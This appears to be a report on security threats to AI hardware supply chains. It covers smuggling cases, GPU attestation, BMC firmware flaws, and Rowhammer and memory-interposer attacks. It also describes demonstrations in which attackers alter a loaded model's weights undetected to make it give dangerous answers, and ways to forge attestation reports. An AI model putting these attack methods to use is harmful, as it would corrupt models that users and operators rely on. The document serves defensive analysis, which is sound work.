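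Neither programme was designed to cover commercial AI accelerators. The accreditation rule applies to custom military chips, but most of the Pentagon's chips are ordinary commercial products. Quantifiable assurance, as the Pentagon was developing it in 2023, also left those products out. The accredited factories were well behind the 4-nanometre-class process that Blackwell needs. GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometre process gained accreditation in March 2023, and the panel found no plan to accredit anything more advanced.

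Intel may narrow that gap. *Intel Foundry completes US microelectronics prototype program* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the company has finished a defence-backed project tied to 18A, a manufacturing process more advanced than Blackwell's. A successful programme could give military designers access to a modern American factory, but it would not change how TSMC makes GPUs for commercial customers.

### Bans on particular suppliers

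Governments can also refuse to buy from companies they distrust. A US law passed in 2018 bars federal agencies from buying telecommunications and video equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies. A second law, passed in 2022, will bar them from December 2027 from buying electronics that contain chips from the Chinese foundry SMIC or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. In May 2023, China told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, one of the three main suppliers of high-bandwidth memory.

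The American bans have little effect on the main parts of a leading US-designed accelerator, because none of the banned companies makes its processor or memory. They could matter more for the cheap supporting chips on a server board, such as the flash memory that holds firmware. The bans don't apply to private buyers unless they also sell to the government. A ban removes the named company's opportunity to tamper, but not that of a dishonest employee at a permitted supplier.

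### From the packaging plant to the data centre

After the wafers leave the foundry, more companies handle the product, and each keeps its own records. Testers usually write an identifier into tiny fuses on each die. The packaging plant prints a code on the outside of the package, and the board and the finished server each get a serial number. If every company records which parts went into which product, the manufacturer can trace a faulty server back to a particular wafer. The buyer normally sees only the last few of these numbers, on stickers.

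Funding for security has started to reach this part of the supply chain, at least for defence. Defense and Munitions reports that SkyWater's packaging plant in Florida, which has a Pentagon-funded expansion worth up to $190 million, gained trusted-supplier accreditation. IPC's *Validation Services* describes IPC-1791, a standard for companies that want to qualify as trusted designers, fabricators or assemblers of circuit boards. Commercial manufacturers can also apply, but the standard does not require AI server makers to take part.

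Sellers also issue certificates of conformity, in which they declare that a part is genuine and meets its specification. The certificate gives the buyer legal recourse, but a dishonest seller can sign a false one. Some server makers add a digitally signed list of the components they installed, which the buyer can compare with the machine on arrival. This catches a swapped memory module or network card, but could easily miss a small added chip that the rest of the machine doesn't detect.

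To protect a shipment in transit, the sender can use numbered seals and tape that tears visibly, and send the seal numbers to the buyer separately. These measures are cheap, and an intruder needs matching seals and tape to hide the tampering. They don't help if the warehouse worker who receives the shipment cuts the tape without looking, or if a state agency intercepts the shipment and has the time and equipment to reseal it properly.

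#### Counterfeits

Counterfeiters try to profit by passing off a part as a more valuable one. Copying a Blackwell processor requires a leading-edge factory, so fake accelerators are more likely to be used chips sold as new, slower models with altered markings, or boards that don't work at all. Inspectors check whether the markings rub off with solvent, X-ray the package to compare it with a genuine one, and run the part at its rated speed. The speed test is hard to cheat because a slower chip can't match the rated performance.

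All of these checks are designed to detect substandard parts, so an authentic accelerator with a small malicious change could pass every one of them. Buying only from the manufacturer or its authorised sellers helps against both problems because fewer strangers handle the part. US defence contractors have to do this when such a source is available, but commercial buyers don't have to.

#### Checks by large cloud companies

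The biggest buyers have much more control than smaller ones. Companies such as Google and Amazon design many of their own server boards, choose the component suppliers and deal directly with the contract manufacturers. When the machines arrive, the buyer can check the components against its order, install firmware it has approved, and run demanding workloads for hours or days. The buyer returns machines that overheat, run slowly or give wrong answers.

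This testing is meant to find faulty hardware. It would also reveal a fake, but not a trojan with a rare trigger. A company that buys a single server from a reseller can run the same workloads, but it can't see the factory's records or compare its server with a thousand identical machines.

### The smuggling cases

Criminal cases over smuggled AI servers have shown how poorly sellers can track their products. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, so servers that contain them are valuable contraband. The biggest case involves Super Micro, a Californian company that builds servers around NVIDIA's GPUs.

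The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. In the alleged scheme, the servers often went from US assembly lines to the manufacturer's site in Taiwan and then to the buyer. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly took this route within a few weeks in April and May 2025.

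EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the manufacturer's compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers when they audited the buyer in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the staff were shown non-working replicas because the real machines were already in China. Before a later inspection by the US Commerce Department, a surveillance camera filmed two men using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes.

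#### Who has been charged

One defendant, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors describe as a broker and "fixer", pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) lists them as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, has pleaded not guilty. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a former manager in Taiwan, had not appeared in court.

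Prosecutors added another defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, on 8 December 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the group acted partly on behalf of a company called Megaspeed and its customers. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes Shao as a Chinese electronics executive. The case against Shao, Liaw and Chang remains unproven. Super Micro is not a defendant and says that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

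In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people over AI server exports to China, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), or eight according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). Those charged include an NVIDIA manager and two former Super Micro employees. Prosecutors say 74 servers reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. Another 56 never left Taiwan. Orders of more than eight servers require staff to visit the customer, but prosecutors call the NVIDIA manager the "key figure" who authorised the release of the GPUs.

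In another US case, three people were charged with trying to send chips to China through Thailand, according to MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026). In a Houston case, prosecutors allege that a warehouse replaced NVIDIA's markings on the goods with labels for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", according to EconoTimes.

#### Why diversion is not tampering

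The allegations in these cases concern genuine hardware that went to the wrong country. They do not include altered circuits or malicious firmware, and the smugglers' customers were paying for working servers. The cases are good evidence that custody records can be false, but not that anyone has tampered with an accelerator.

Some of the same weaknesses could help someone tamper with the hardware, though. The audits relied on stickers and appearance, although switching on a few machines would have exposed the replicas. According to prosecutors, the paperwork named an owner who no longer had the servers. People in a warehouse also had time to open and repack whole consignments, which is the kind of access someone would need to add a component or load different firmware.

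These cases probably make custody look weaker than it is for an honest buyer. In the Super Micro case, the company that received the servers allegedly helped deceive the manufacturer. A data-centre operator who fears tampering wants to find it, and will discover a replica when it fails to start. Someone who later buys a diverted server second-hand faces a greater risk, because its real history may not appear in any record.

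### Does domestic manufacture help?

Governments in the United States and Europe are spending heavily to bring chip manufacturing home. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) cites an American share of 0% of the world's capacity to make chips below 10 nanometres. The Pentagon needs commercial plants nearby because it cannot fix this with a factory of its own. As the National Academies explain, it needs many kinds of chip in small numbers, and a leading-edge plant is too expensive to run that way.

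Chip plants outside Taiwan would reduce supply risk. If a blockade or an earthquake stopped production in Taiwan, a factory in Arizona could keep working, provided it had the materials and somewhere to package the chips. TSMC produced its first Blackwell wafer in Arizona in October 2025, but the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging then. Europe is further behind for accelerators, since TSMC's joint plant in Dresden is planned for 12-nanometre and older processes.

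Domestic production helps less against tampering. A foreign government would find it harder to coerce a domestic factory, and local police can investigate its staff, but a dishonest employee can work anywhere. Manufacturing in the United States will not by itself keep chips free of malware or added circuits, according to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies (2024). If Coleman's panel is right about where the risks are, wafer production was already the hardest step to attack, so moving packaging and testing would probably prevent more tampering.

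The benefit also depends on which government the buyer trusts. For a French company worried about American pressure on NVIDIA, production in Arizona puts one more step under American control. Domestic assembly also does not make it possible to track a server after it is sold. The $510 million worth of servers that allegedly went to China in the spring of 2025 had all been assembled in the United States.

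## How delivered hardware proves what it is running, and where that has failed

A buyer who cannot trace a server's journey can still get evidence from the machine itself. Modern accelerators contain keys and circuits that check the firmware at start-up and report the result to the owner. A smuggler can move a serial-number sticker with a hair dryer, but forging one of these reports requires a secret key or a way around the check. The reports mostly describe the firmware at start-up, so they don't show later changes. They also don't reveal problems in parts of the server that send no report.

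### From a factory key to a signed report

Secure boot stops a device from running firmware that its vendor has not approved. Attestation gives somebody outside the machine a signed statement of the device's identity and the firmware it is running. On a current data-centre GPU, the two work together in roughly six steps:

1. During manufacture, each chip receives its own private key, usually stored in tiny fuses that ordinary software cannot read. The vendor issues a certificate for the matching public key, so that others can later confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip. The chip also stores what it needs to recognise the vendor's signature on firmware.
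2. When the power comes on, the chip runs a short program fixed in its circuitry. This program and the hardware around it are the root of trust, the part whose correctness everyone has to assume because nothing runs earlier that could check it.
3. The root of trust loads the first piece of firmware and checks the vendor's signature. If the signature is wrong, the chip refuses to run the firmware. If it is right, that piece starts and checks the next one in the same way.
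4. The chip also calculates a cryptographic hash of each piece, a short fingerprint that changes completely if one bit of the firmware changes. Engineers call this fingerprint a measurement.
5. The customer's software sends the chip a random number. The chip puts the number and the measurements into a report and signs it. An attacker cannot reuse an old report, because it would contain the wrong number.
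6. The customer's software, or a service working for it, confirms that the certificate is genuine and that the vendor has not withdrawn it. It then compares the measurements with reference values that the vendor publishes.

NVIDIA runs such a service for its GPUs. It checks the GPU's report together with measurements from the server's main Intel or AMD processor, because that processor controls the GPU. If everything matches, the customer can release secrets to the machine, such as the key that decrypts a model's weights. This exchange typically happens once, at start-up, and does not delay the model's answers afterwards.

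The procedure works well against several kinds of tampering in transit. If someone loads unapproved firmware onto a GPU in a warehouse, the GPU should block it from starting. A fake GPU has no certified key, so it cannot sign a report.

Attestation has also spread from single GPUs to larger systems. For servers with eight H100 or H200 GPUs, NVIDIA now has a mode that measures the configuration of the GPUs and the four switches that connect them. To improve performance, this mode leaves traffic between the GPUs unencrypted, so the customer has to trust that nobody has attached a probe to the board.

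Old firmware with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so an attacker could reinstall it to bring the flaw back. Vendors can prevent this by recording a minimum version in fuses, which no one can reset. Operators don't always welcome this, because it also stops them from going back to an older version when an update causes trouble.

### An open root of trust and outside firmware reviews

Each chip vendor traditionally designed its own root of trust and kept the details secret, so customers had to assume it was correct without being able to examine it. In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA set out to change this with Caliptra, a root of trust with a public design that a chip company can build into a processor or accelerator as an IP core. They developed it through the Open Compute Project, where data-centre operators and their suppliers share hardware designs.

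Caliptra ties a device's signing keys to the firmware it runs. Each stage of the start-up process derives a new secret from the previous one:

new secret = F(old secret, hash of the next firmware)

F is a one-way function, so later firmware cannot recover the old secret from the new one. The chip makes a signing key from the new secret. Changing the firmware changes its hash, which changes the new secret and the key. The altered firmware can still sign a report, but not with the approved version's key.

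Anyone can check Caliptra's code for mistakes, and several large companies have a commercial reason to do so. A mistake they all missed would affect every chip that uses the core. Publishing the code also doesn't prove that a particular chip matches it, since a foundry could alter the core as it could any other circuit.

The firmware that starts after the root of trust is a much larger body of code, and most of it remains secret. In 2023, the Open Compute Project introduced a programme called S.A.F.E. to review this firmware. A device vendor hires an approved security company, which examines the source code and publishes a short signed report listing the unresolved flaws and the hash of the version reviewed. A data-centre operator can compare that hash with the measurement in the device's attestation report to confirm that the device is running the reviewed code.

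A firmware review is better than trusting the vendor's word, but reviewers have limited time and a lot of code to read. *Broken Trust* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2026) counts 8.9 million lines of C code in the firmware of a baseboard management controller (BMC), including its operating system and libraries, compared with 6.5 million in a standard configuration of the Linux kernel. A review can concentrate on the update mechanism and other likely targets, but it cannot show that so much code is free of serious flaws. The vendor also pays the reviewer, and each new version needs at least a partial new review.

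### What a correct report leaves out

A GPU with a trojan in its silicon or a dangerous bug in its firmware would still produce a valid attestation report, because the firmware would be exactly what the vendor signed. A signature shows who approved the code and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the code is free of bugs.

The same applies if the vendor deliberately signs malicious firmware or loses control of its signing key. In 2024, the security company Binarly found that hundreds of computer models from several major manufacturers relied for secure boot on a sample key labelled "DO NOT TRUST". The key came from a firmware supplier's development kit, and the manufacturers had neglected to replace it. Its private half had leaked, and anyone who had it could get malicious start-up software past the check on those machines.

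A more general limitation is when the measurements are taken. According to Intel's *Runtime Integrity Measure and Attest Trust Domain*, attestation concentrates on start-up and leaves a "notable gap" while the machine runs. Galanou (2025), in *Trust Alchemist*, explains that the evidence from a protected virtual machine often covers only its firmware, or its firmware and the core of the operating system. It usually doesn't cover applications that start later, such as the software that serves an AI model.

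MITRE has proposed a framework for checking systems continuously. As the Cloud Security Alliance describes it, the framework separates the hardware platform, the software that was supposed to load, and the state of the running system. Ordinary attestation provides some evidence about the first two, but a model's weights become part of the third once the server copies them into memory, where they may stay for weeks.

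### The Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstration

On 29 October 2026, the security company Eclypsium published a demonstration of an attack on model weights that a server had already loaded. Eclypsium worked with NVIDIA and used NVIDIA's platform. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that changing a model's weights made it give a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. It also reports that an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking medical help at once. The attack took less than a minute, and a user would not have noticed it.

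The attack begins with an intruder who already has powerful access inside the server. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium as saying that "a sufficiently privileged component" can alter a model in memory after the normal checks have finished. That component could be software, firmware, a memory controller, a management processor or a device that moves data in and out, according to Geller (2026) in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*. The easiest target is the host, the server's general-purpose computer with its operating system and graphics drivers. 何 describes the changes to the weights as remote, so the intruder would not need physical access to the server.

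This attack doesn't require an altered circuit, although Lyngaas (2026) presents it as an attack on hardware in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. The intruder could get the necessary access by ordinary hacking, through a malicious firmware update, or by tampering with a board before delivery. The demonstration shows how useful that access is to an attacker, but gives little indication of how hard it is to get. The difficulty would differ greatly between a well-run AI laboratory and a company with a single, poorly secured server.

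Unlike chip designers and foundries, the intruder also doesn't have to guess which model the hardware will run, because the model is already loaded. The changes can be less conspicuous than bad medical advice. Geller quotes Eclypsium's warning that a subtle change could make a model that writes software weaken a security check or choose an unsafe component.

#### What monitoring missed

Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) emphasises that traditional security controls did not detect the compromise. Those controls can verify the model when the server loads it, but the intruder made the changes later, so that check would have passed.

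Another security company, Stealthium, reached a similar conclusion a few days earlier. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) used a malicious program to rewrite a model's weights in GPU memory and corrupt its answers. They explain that security tools built to watch a server's main processor miss this kind of attack. Their own monitoring product detected it in their laboratory, but they were looking for an attack they had set up themselves.

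Rechecking the loaded weights periodically could detect later changes. This should add little overhead, since a GPU running an ordinary language model already reads all the weights to produce each token. If the host runs the check, an intruder who controls it could falsify the result or restore the correct weights just before each check. A check inside the GPU's protected firmware would be more reliable, but it would still miss the weight-swapping trojan in *Evil from Within*, which leaves the copy in memory unchanged.

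#### Responses and interests

According to Geller, Eclypsium wants AI laboratories to add safeguards at this level and wants the businesses that use their models to oversee them. 何 reports that an NVIDIA spokesperson told reporters the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections effectively block this route. These positions are compatible because the protections can keep the host from writing to the GPU's memory, but only if operators switch them on and configure them correctly.

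Eclypsium and NVIDIA both have security products to sell. Eclypsium (2025) says it protects hardware, firmware and software infrastructure, and announced in December 2025 that it had joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups. NVIDIA launched a new security platform around the time of the demonstration. But two independent hardware-security experts endorsed the findings, and Eclypsium briefed the NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The basic claim is also unsurprising, because anyone who can write to a model's memory can change the model. Eclypsium's commercial interest is a better reason to doubt claims about how common the danger is than to doubt that the attack works.

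### Flaws in baseboard management controllers

The BMC is one of the best places to get that kind of access. According to *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, a single login provides access to the server's keyboard, screen and mouse and the choice of what it starts from, as well as the power switch and firmware updates. An intruder with that login can restart the server with different software. Reinstalling the operating system afterwards doesn't remove anything the intruder has left in the BMC.

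NVIDIA, whose DGX H100 servers depend on BMCs, warns that these controllers often run outside normal security monitoring and that a compromise can be hard or impossible to detect. NVIDIA's own products have had serious flaws. Eclypsium's *Securing Supply Chains for GenAI Models and Hardware* describes one in DGX servers, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, that would have let an attacker without a password run programs on the BMC. The attacker could then have installed a lasting backdoor that gave them control over the models on the server and their training data.

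#### A flaw that attackers used

The most important case since 2024 is a flaw in MegaRAC, BMC firmware that the American company AMI supplies to many server makers. The flaw, catalogued as CVE-2024-54085, let an attacker bypass the login over a network. Eclypsium disclosed it in March 2025. On 25 June 2025, CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. It was reportedly the first BMC flaw on that list, according to Cybersecurity News.

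CISA's listing shows that BMC attacks have happened outside the laboratory, but it doesn't identify victims or attackers, so it doesn't show that anyone has altered an AI model this way. The flaw came from a shared supplier, so customers who had taken care to buy from different server makers could still have had it in all their machines.

#### Flaws in the protection itself

The DEF CON version of *Lights Out* includes a timeline that lists CVE-2024-36435, a 2024 flaw in Supermicro's BMCs that an attacker could use before logging in. NVIDIA's researchers also found CVE-2024-10237, a weakness in how Supermicro's BMCs check new firmware. Supermicro's fix was incomplete, and in 2025 researchers disclosed a way around it, CVE-2025-7937.

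They disclosed a second flaw, CVE-2025-6198, at the same time. AllMind AI reports that it bypasses the BMC's hardware root of trust, contradicting earlier assurances from Supermicro's security team. Either flaw lets an attacker install malicious firmware that the BMC accepts as genuine. The severity rating was only medium, probably because the attacker first needs administrator access to the BMC. But a flaw like CVE-2024-36435 might provide that access, and the combination is much more serious than either flaw alone.

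Attackers could also exploit these flaws even if the owner makes no mistake. *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* raises the possibility of an attacker breaking into the servers that distribute updates and replacing the genuine firmware. Owners would then install the malicious version, and the BMC's checks would not stop it. A dishonest reseller could install malicious firmware on a machine in stock. A root of trust should prevent both attacks, but only if the code that uses it is correct.

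Operators can considerably reduce the danger by keeping BMCs on a separate network that few people can reach, installing updates promptly, and limiting who has administrator access. Large cloud companies usually do this. A small company that connects its server's management port to the office network, or to the internet, is much more exposed.

### GPUHammer and its successors

Some attacks don't need control over the firmware. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card, the NVIDIA A6000. Rowhammer flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows, and had previously been a problem for ordinary processors. The A6000 is a workstation card with GDDR6 memory that some cloud companies also rent out.

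Researchers produced eight bit flips in the four sections of memory they attacked. They then used such flips to damage five well-known image-recognition networks, and a single flipped bit reduced accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points, depending on the network. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, gives the worst result as a fall from 80% to 0.1%, about what random guessing would achieve with 1,000 classes.

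Changing one bit could have such a large effect because it was the top bit of a weight's exponent. In the 16-bit numbers these networks used, changing that bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies a small weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and overwhelms the other terms in its neuron's sum.

The attacker in this experiment is another customer who shares the GPU and can run programs on it without special privileges. Only a few memory cells are vulnerable, so the attacker also has to get the victim's weights stored in one of them. A company that doesn't share its GPUs with strangers faces much less risk from this attack.

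#### An accident, not tampering

Osborne discusses GPUHammer alongside firmware bypasses and counterfeit chips, but better control of the supply chain would not have prevented it. GPUHammer exploits Rowhammer, a side effect of packing memory cells closely together. Memory makers add circuits to suppress this effect, though a card that nobody has tampered with can still be vulnerable. A saboteur at a memory company could in principle weaken those circuits and pass it off as a mistake, but nothing suggests that anyone did so here.

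#### Error correction and NVIDIA's advice

The Toronto team ran its first attack with error-correcting code (ECC) switched off. ECC stores extra bits with the data, one byte for every 16 on these cards according to earlier analyses. The card uses these bits to repair one wrong bit in each group and detect two, but three or more can cause a false repair. Some owners leave ECC off because it takes up 6.25% of the card's memory and can slow the card by up to 10%.

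The researchers told NVIDIA about the problem in January 2025. NVIDIA confirmed it and recommended turning on ECC. That was good advice against an attack that flipped single bits, but later attacks flipped many more.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares five attacks on the A6000. The counts come from each team's own tests with ECC switched off, so differences between individual cards may explain some of the variation. The IOMMU in the last column is a hardware filter that limits which parts of the server's main memory a device can reach.

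| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined a model's accuracy |
| GeForge | 18 | Took control of the server with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Took control of the server with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Took control of the server with the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Took control of the server with ECC and the IOMMU on |

The paper's headline figure, a 23,500-fold increase over GPUHammer, compares the older A6000 result with one from the A5000, a more vulnerable card. On the A6000 alone, the increase is about 7,200-fold, which is still enough to overwhelm ECC. In the paper's tests across four types of card, there were 387 places where two bits flipped in the same group and two places where three did.

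With ECC on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour during the attack. Each error stopped everything running on the card until someone reset it. If recovery takes 18 minutes, the attack would disable a cloud server for about five and a half hours a day. The more serious attack needed about four days of preparation on a particular card. After that, the researchers could take over the server in a few minutes, starting from an ordinary user's program. An attacker who controls the server no longer has to look for a vulnerable weight, and could change the model in memory as in Eclypsium's demonstration.

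#### Which accelerators are affected

All four vulnerable cards are workstation models from NVIDIA's Ampere generation, which launched in 2020. The attack produced no flips on the newer GDDR6 cards that the researchers tested, or on cards with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the kind used in data-centre accelerators such as the H100 and Blackwell. There is therefore no evidence that it works on the machines that train and run the largest models.

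This may not last. As the 2025 paper notes, laboratory tests on an older generation of HBM have flipped bits after about 20,000 accesses to a row, so the memory isn't inherently immune. Lin and colleagues think that newer cards could also be vulnerable to several flips at once. In a little over a year, GPU Rowhammer attacks advanced from causing eight bit flips to taking control of a server despite ECC, so one set of tests that finds no flips is weak evidence that the next attack will fail. The researchers disclosed GPUThor to NVIDIA in April 2026, and NVIDIA asked them to keep it secret until 25 August, when it planned to publish a security notice. The researchers recommend stronger error correction and better protective circuits in the memory itself, neither of which an owner can add to an existing card.

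### Physical attacks on confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to let a customer rent a GPU without having to trust the company that owns the server. The server's processor encrypts the customer's data in main memory, keeps the owner's software from accessing it, and uses attestation to show the customer that the protection is on. Intel's main version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. NVIDIA checks the attestation reports from these processors together with the GPU's report.

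Researchers have repeatedly broken this protection by placing an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and a memory module. In October 2025, Battering RAM did this with a $50 device on DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail, published the same month, worked on DDR5, the current type. It only read the memory traffic, but that was enough to extract the keys that some Intel processors use to sign attestation reports. TEE.fail then used the keys to make AI workloads appear to be running under NVIDIA's GPU protection when they had no protection.

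DDRop, an attack published in September 2026 by researchers at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, changes what is in DDR5 memory. It uses an interposer that costs under $200, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The attack works because processors using Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP encrypt data but don't check that it is the latest version, a compromise that lets them protect large amounts of memory efficiently. If the interposer discards an update, the processor reads and accepts the old data.

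On Intel's TDX, the researchers used this to read a protected customer's memory. They also overwrote the measurement that a virtual machine presents to show it started in a trusted state, so a machine under the attacker's control could pass the check. They demonstrated the memory reading only in TDX's default mode, and Intel offers another mode.

#### What these attacks mean for attestation

The cryptography behind the reports still works, so a valid signature proves that someone used the right key. But DDRop shows that a correctly signed report may be false, and TEE.fail shows that an attacker may have extracted the key from the processor. A vendor can revoke a stolen key once it learns of the theft, but it may not find out if the thief is careful.

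GPU attestation indirectly has the same weakness. An H100's memory is inside the package, where these interposers cannot reach it, but the server's processor uses ordinary memory modules in sockets. NVIDIA checks the reports from both the GPU and the processor because the customer needs both to be true. The customer's protection therefore depends on whichever of the two is cheaper to attack, however well NVIDIA has designed its part.

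The attacks require brief physical access to the server, and DDRop also requires control of its software. Intel and AMD have generally treated such physical attacks as outside what these features promise to prevent. That limit is reasonable for a company running models on its own machines in a building it secures. It is much less satisfactory for a customer renting from an unfamiliar provider, because the provider has both kinds of access and is the party the customer wanted protection from. Such a customer still has to ask who can physically reach the servers, which attestation was supposed to make unnecessary.

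Someone in the supply chain could install an interposer before delivery, but would still need control of the server's software later. A shipper rarely has that control, though a server maker that also supplies the BMC's firmware might.

### How safe hardware is with its firmware and boards included

People who call hardware low-risk are usually thinking of the transistors. Altering those takes a large team or an insider, usually years before anyone knows which model the chip will run. Firmware attacks have none of these obstacles. Attackers have already exploited a BMC flaw over a network, and one skilled person who finds such a flaw can use it against many machines at once. Hardware in the broad sense, which includes firmware, is therefore not low-risk for an organisation with poorly protected BMCs.

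The accelerator's own firmware is easier to verify than the BMC's because it starts from a root of trust in the same chip and customers can check its measurements against published values. The attacks described here went through the server's processor, its BMC or its memory, and none forged a GPU's firmware measurement. A valid GPU report is therefore good evidence that the GPU started with approved firmware, but it is not evidence about the rest of the server.

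Firmware is also much easier to repair than silicon. An owner can update a BMC in minutes, or replace a board for a small fraction of the price of the GPUs attached to it, but nobody can patch a trojan out of a chip. The firmware risk is therefore manageable for an operator with the staff to separate management networks, follow security notices and check firmware regularly. Buyers without such staff depend on whoever does this work for them, and a customer of a small cloud provider may be unable to find out whether anyone does.

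## What is known of real hardware tampering

The BMC flaw that attackers exploited in 2025 was accidental. Deliberate tampering is harder to establish, because it requires the altered device, an authentic internal document or an admission from whoever did it. A few cases come close to that standard, and governments were responsible for most of them. One involves servers that contained AI chips, but nobody altered the chips themselves.

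### Three operations by intelligence services

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 100 countries. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought the company and weakened many of its products to read customers' messages. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF exposed the arrangement in February 2020, drawing on the agencies' internal histories. Iran had arrested a Crypto AG salesman in 1992 because it suspected the machines, but reportedly kept buying them. The weakness was part of the design, so comparing a machine with its drawings would not have revealed it.

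The US National Security Agency tampered with equipment in transit. In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal document from June 2010 in which an NSA manager described the method. Staff diverted shipments of servers and routers to a secret workshop, installed "beacon implants", repacked the boxes and sent them on. Photographs showed them opening a Cisco carton. An implant in equipment bound for Syria's state telecommunications company contacted the agency months later and gave it access to the network. Der Spiegel had already published an NSA catalogue of spying equipment in December 2013. One item used the debugging connector on certain Dell servers to keep the agency's software in place. Cisco later said it shipped some sensitive orders to decoy addresses.

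The third operation used a fake supplier. On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of the Lebanese group Hezbollah exploded, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The attacks killed dozens and injured thousands. Israeli agents had sold the pagers through shell companies under a Taiwanese brand name. According to Reuters, each battery pack hid a thin sheet of explosive and a detonator with no metal parts. Hezbollah had put pagers through airport scanners and found nothing. Israel's prime minister acknowledged the operation in November 2024.

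The pager operation shows that a state will run a supply-chain attack for years and that a wary customer's inspection can fail. It is weaker evidence about chips, because the attackers did not need to know what the pagers would process and chose their victims by making a product for one customer.

### Undocumented functions in commercial chips

In August 2024 Philippe Teuwen, of the French security company Quarkslab, found a backdoor in a smart-card chip from Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics. Hotels and offices use such cards to open doors. Teuwen tried undocumented commands and noticed that the chip responded to some of them. It also accepted a secret key that was the same on every card of that model. Anyone who knows the key and has a card for a few minutes can copy the card.

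The function is certainly in the chip, and anyone with a card can check. It must date from the design stage. Its purpose is unknown, though the result for the hotel is the same whatever the purpose was. Engineers often build in shortcuts for testing, and a similar key for an older Fudan chip also opened some old cards from the European makers NXP and Infineon. Both facts make a Chinese state plan a less convincing explanation, but they don't rule it out.

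Attackers have used a function already present in a chip at least once. In December 2023 the security company Kaspersky reported that intruders who infected its employees' iPhones had bypassed a hardware memory protection by writing to undocumented registers (small control points) in Apple's chips. Kaspersky guessed that Apple's engineers or the factory used the registers for testing, or that somebody had left them in by mistake. It couldn't explain how the intruders learned about them. Data-centre GPUs have test circuits too, so an attacker who obtains the vendor's internal documents may not have to add anything to the chip.

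### Trackers in shipments of AI servers

Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers they thought likely to reach China illegally. The shipments included servers from Dell and Super Micro with chips from NVIDIA and AMD. In one case from 2024, investigators attached large trackers to the boxes and hid smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers. Some resellers had learned to look for the trackers, and one source had seen pictures and videos of people removing them.

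The evidence for this practice is weaker than for the three intelligence operations. It comes mainly from unnamed people who know of the practice, and the government has not published its own account. But several sources agreed, and tracking suspicious shipments is an old method in export-control investigations.

Someone opened AI servers on their way to the buyer, added trackers and sent them on. The trackers don't affect the servers' calculations, but an agency that can do this for a criminal investigation could also add a probe or replace firmware.

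### The Supermicro report

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had arranged for subcontractors in China to add a tiny chip to server boards made for Super Micro. The magazine cited 17 unnamed sources and reported that almost 30 companies were affected, including Apple and Amazon. The alleged chip could interfere with the board's management controller and let outsiders into the server.

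Apple, Amazon and Super Micro denied Bloomberg's story in unusual detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both said they had no reason to doubt the companies' denials. An outside firm hired by Super Micro tested a sample of boards, including types sold to Apple and Amazon, and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its report and published further allegations in February 2021, citing more than 50 people. Super Micro also rejected the new allegations.

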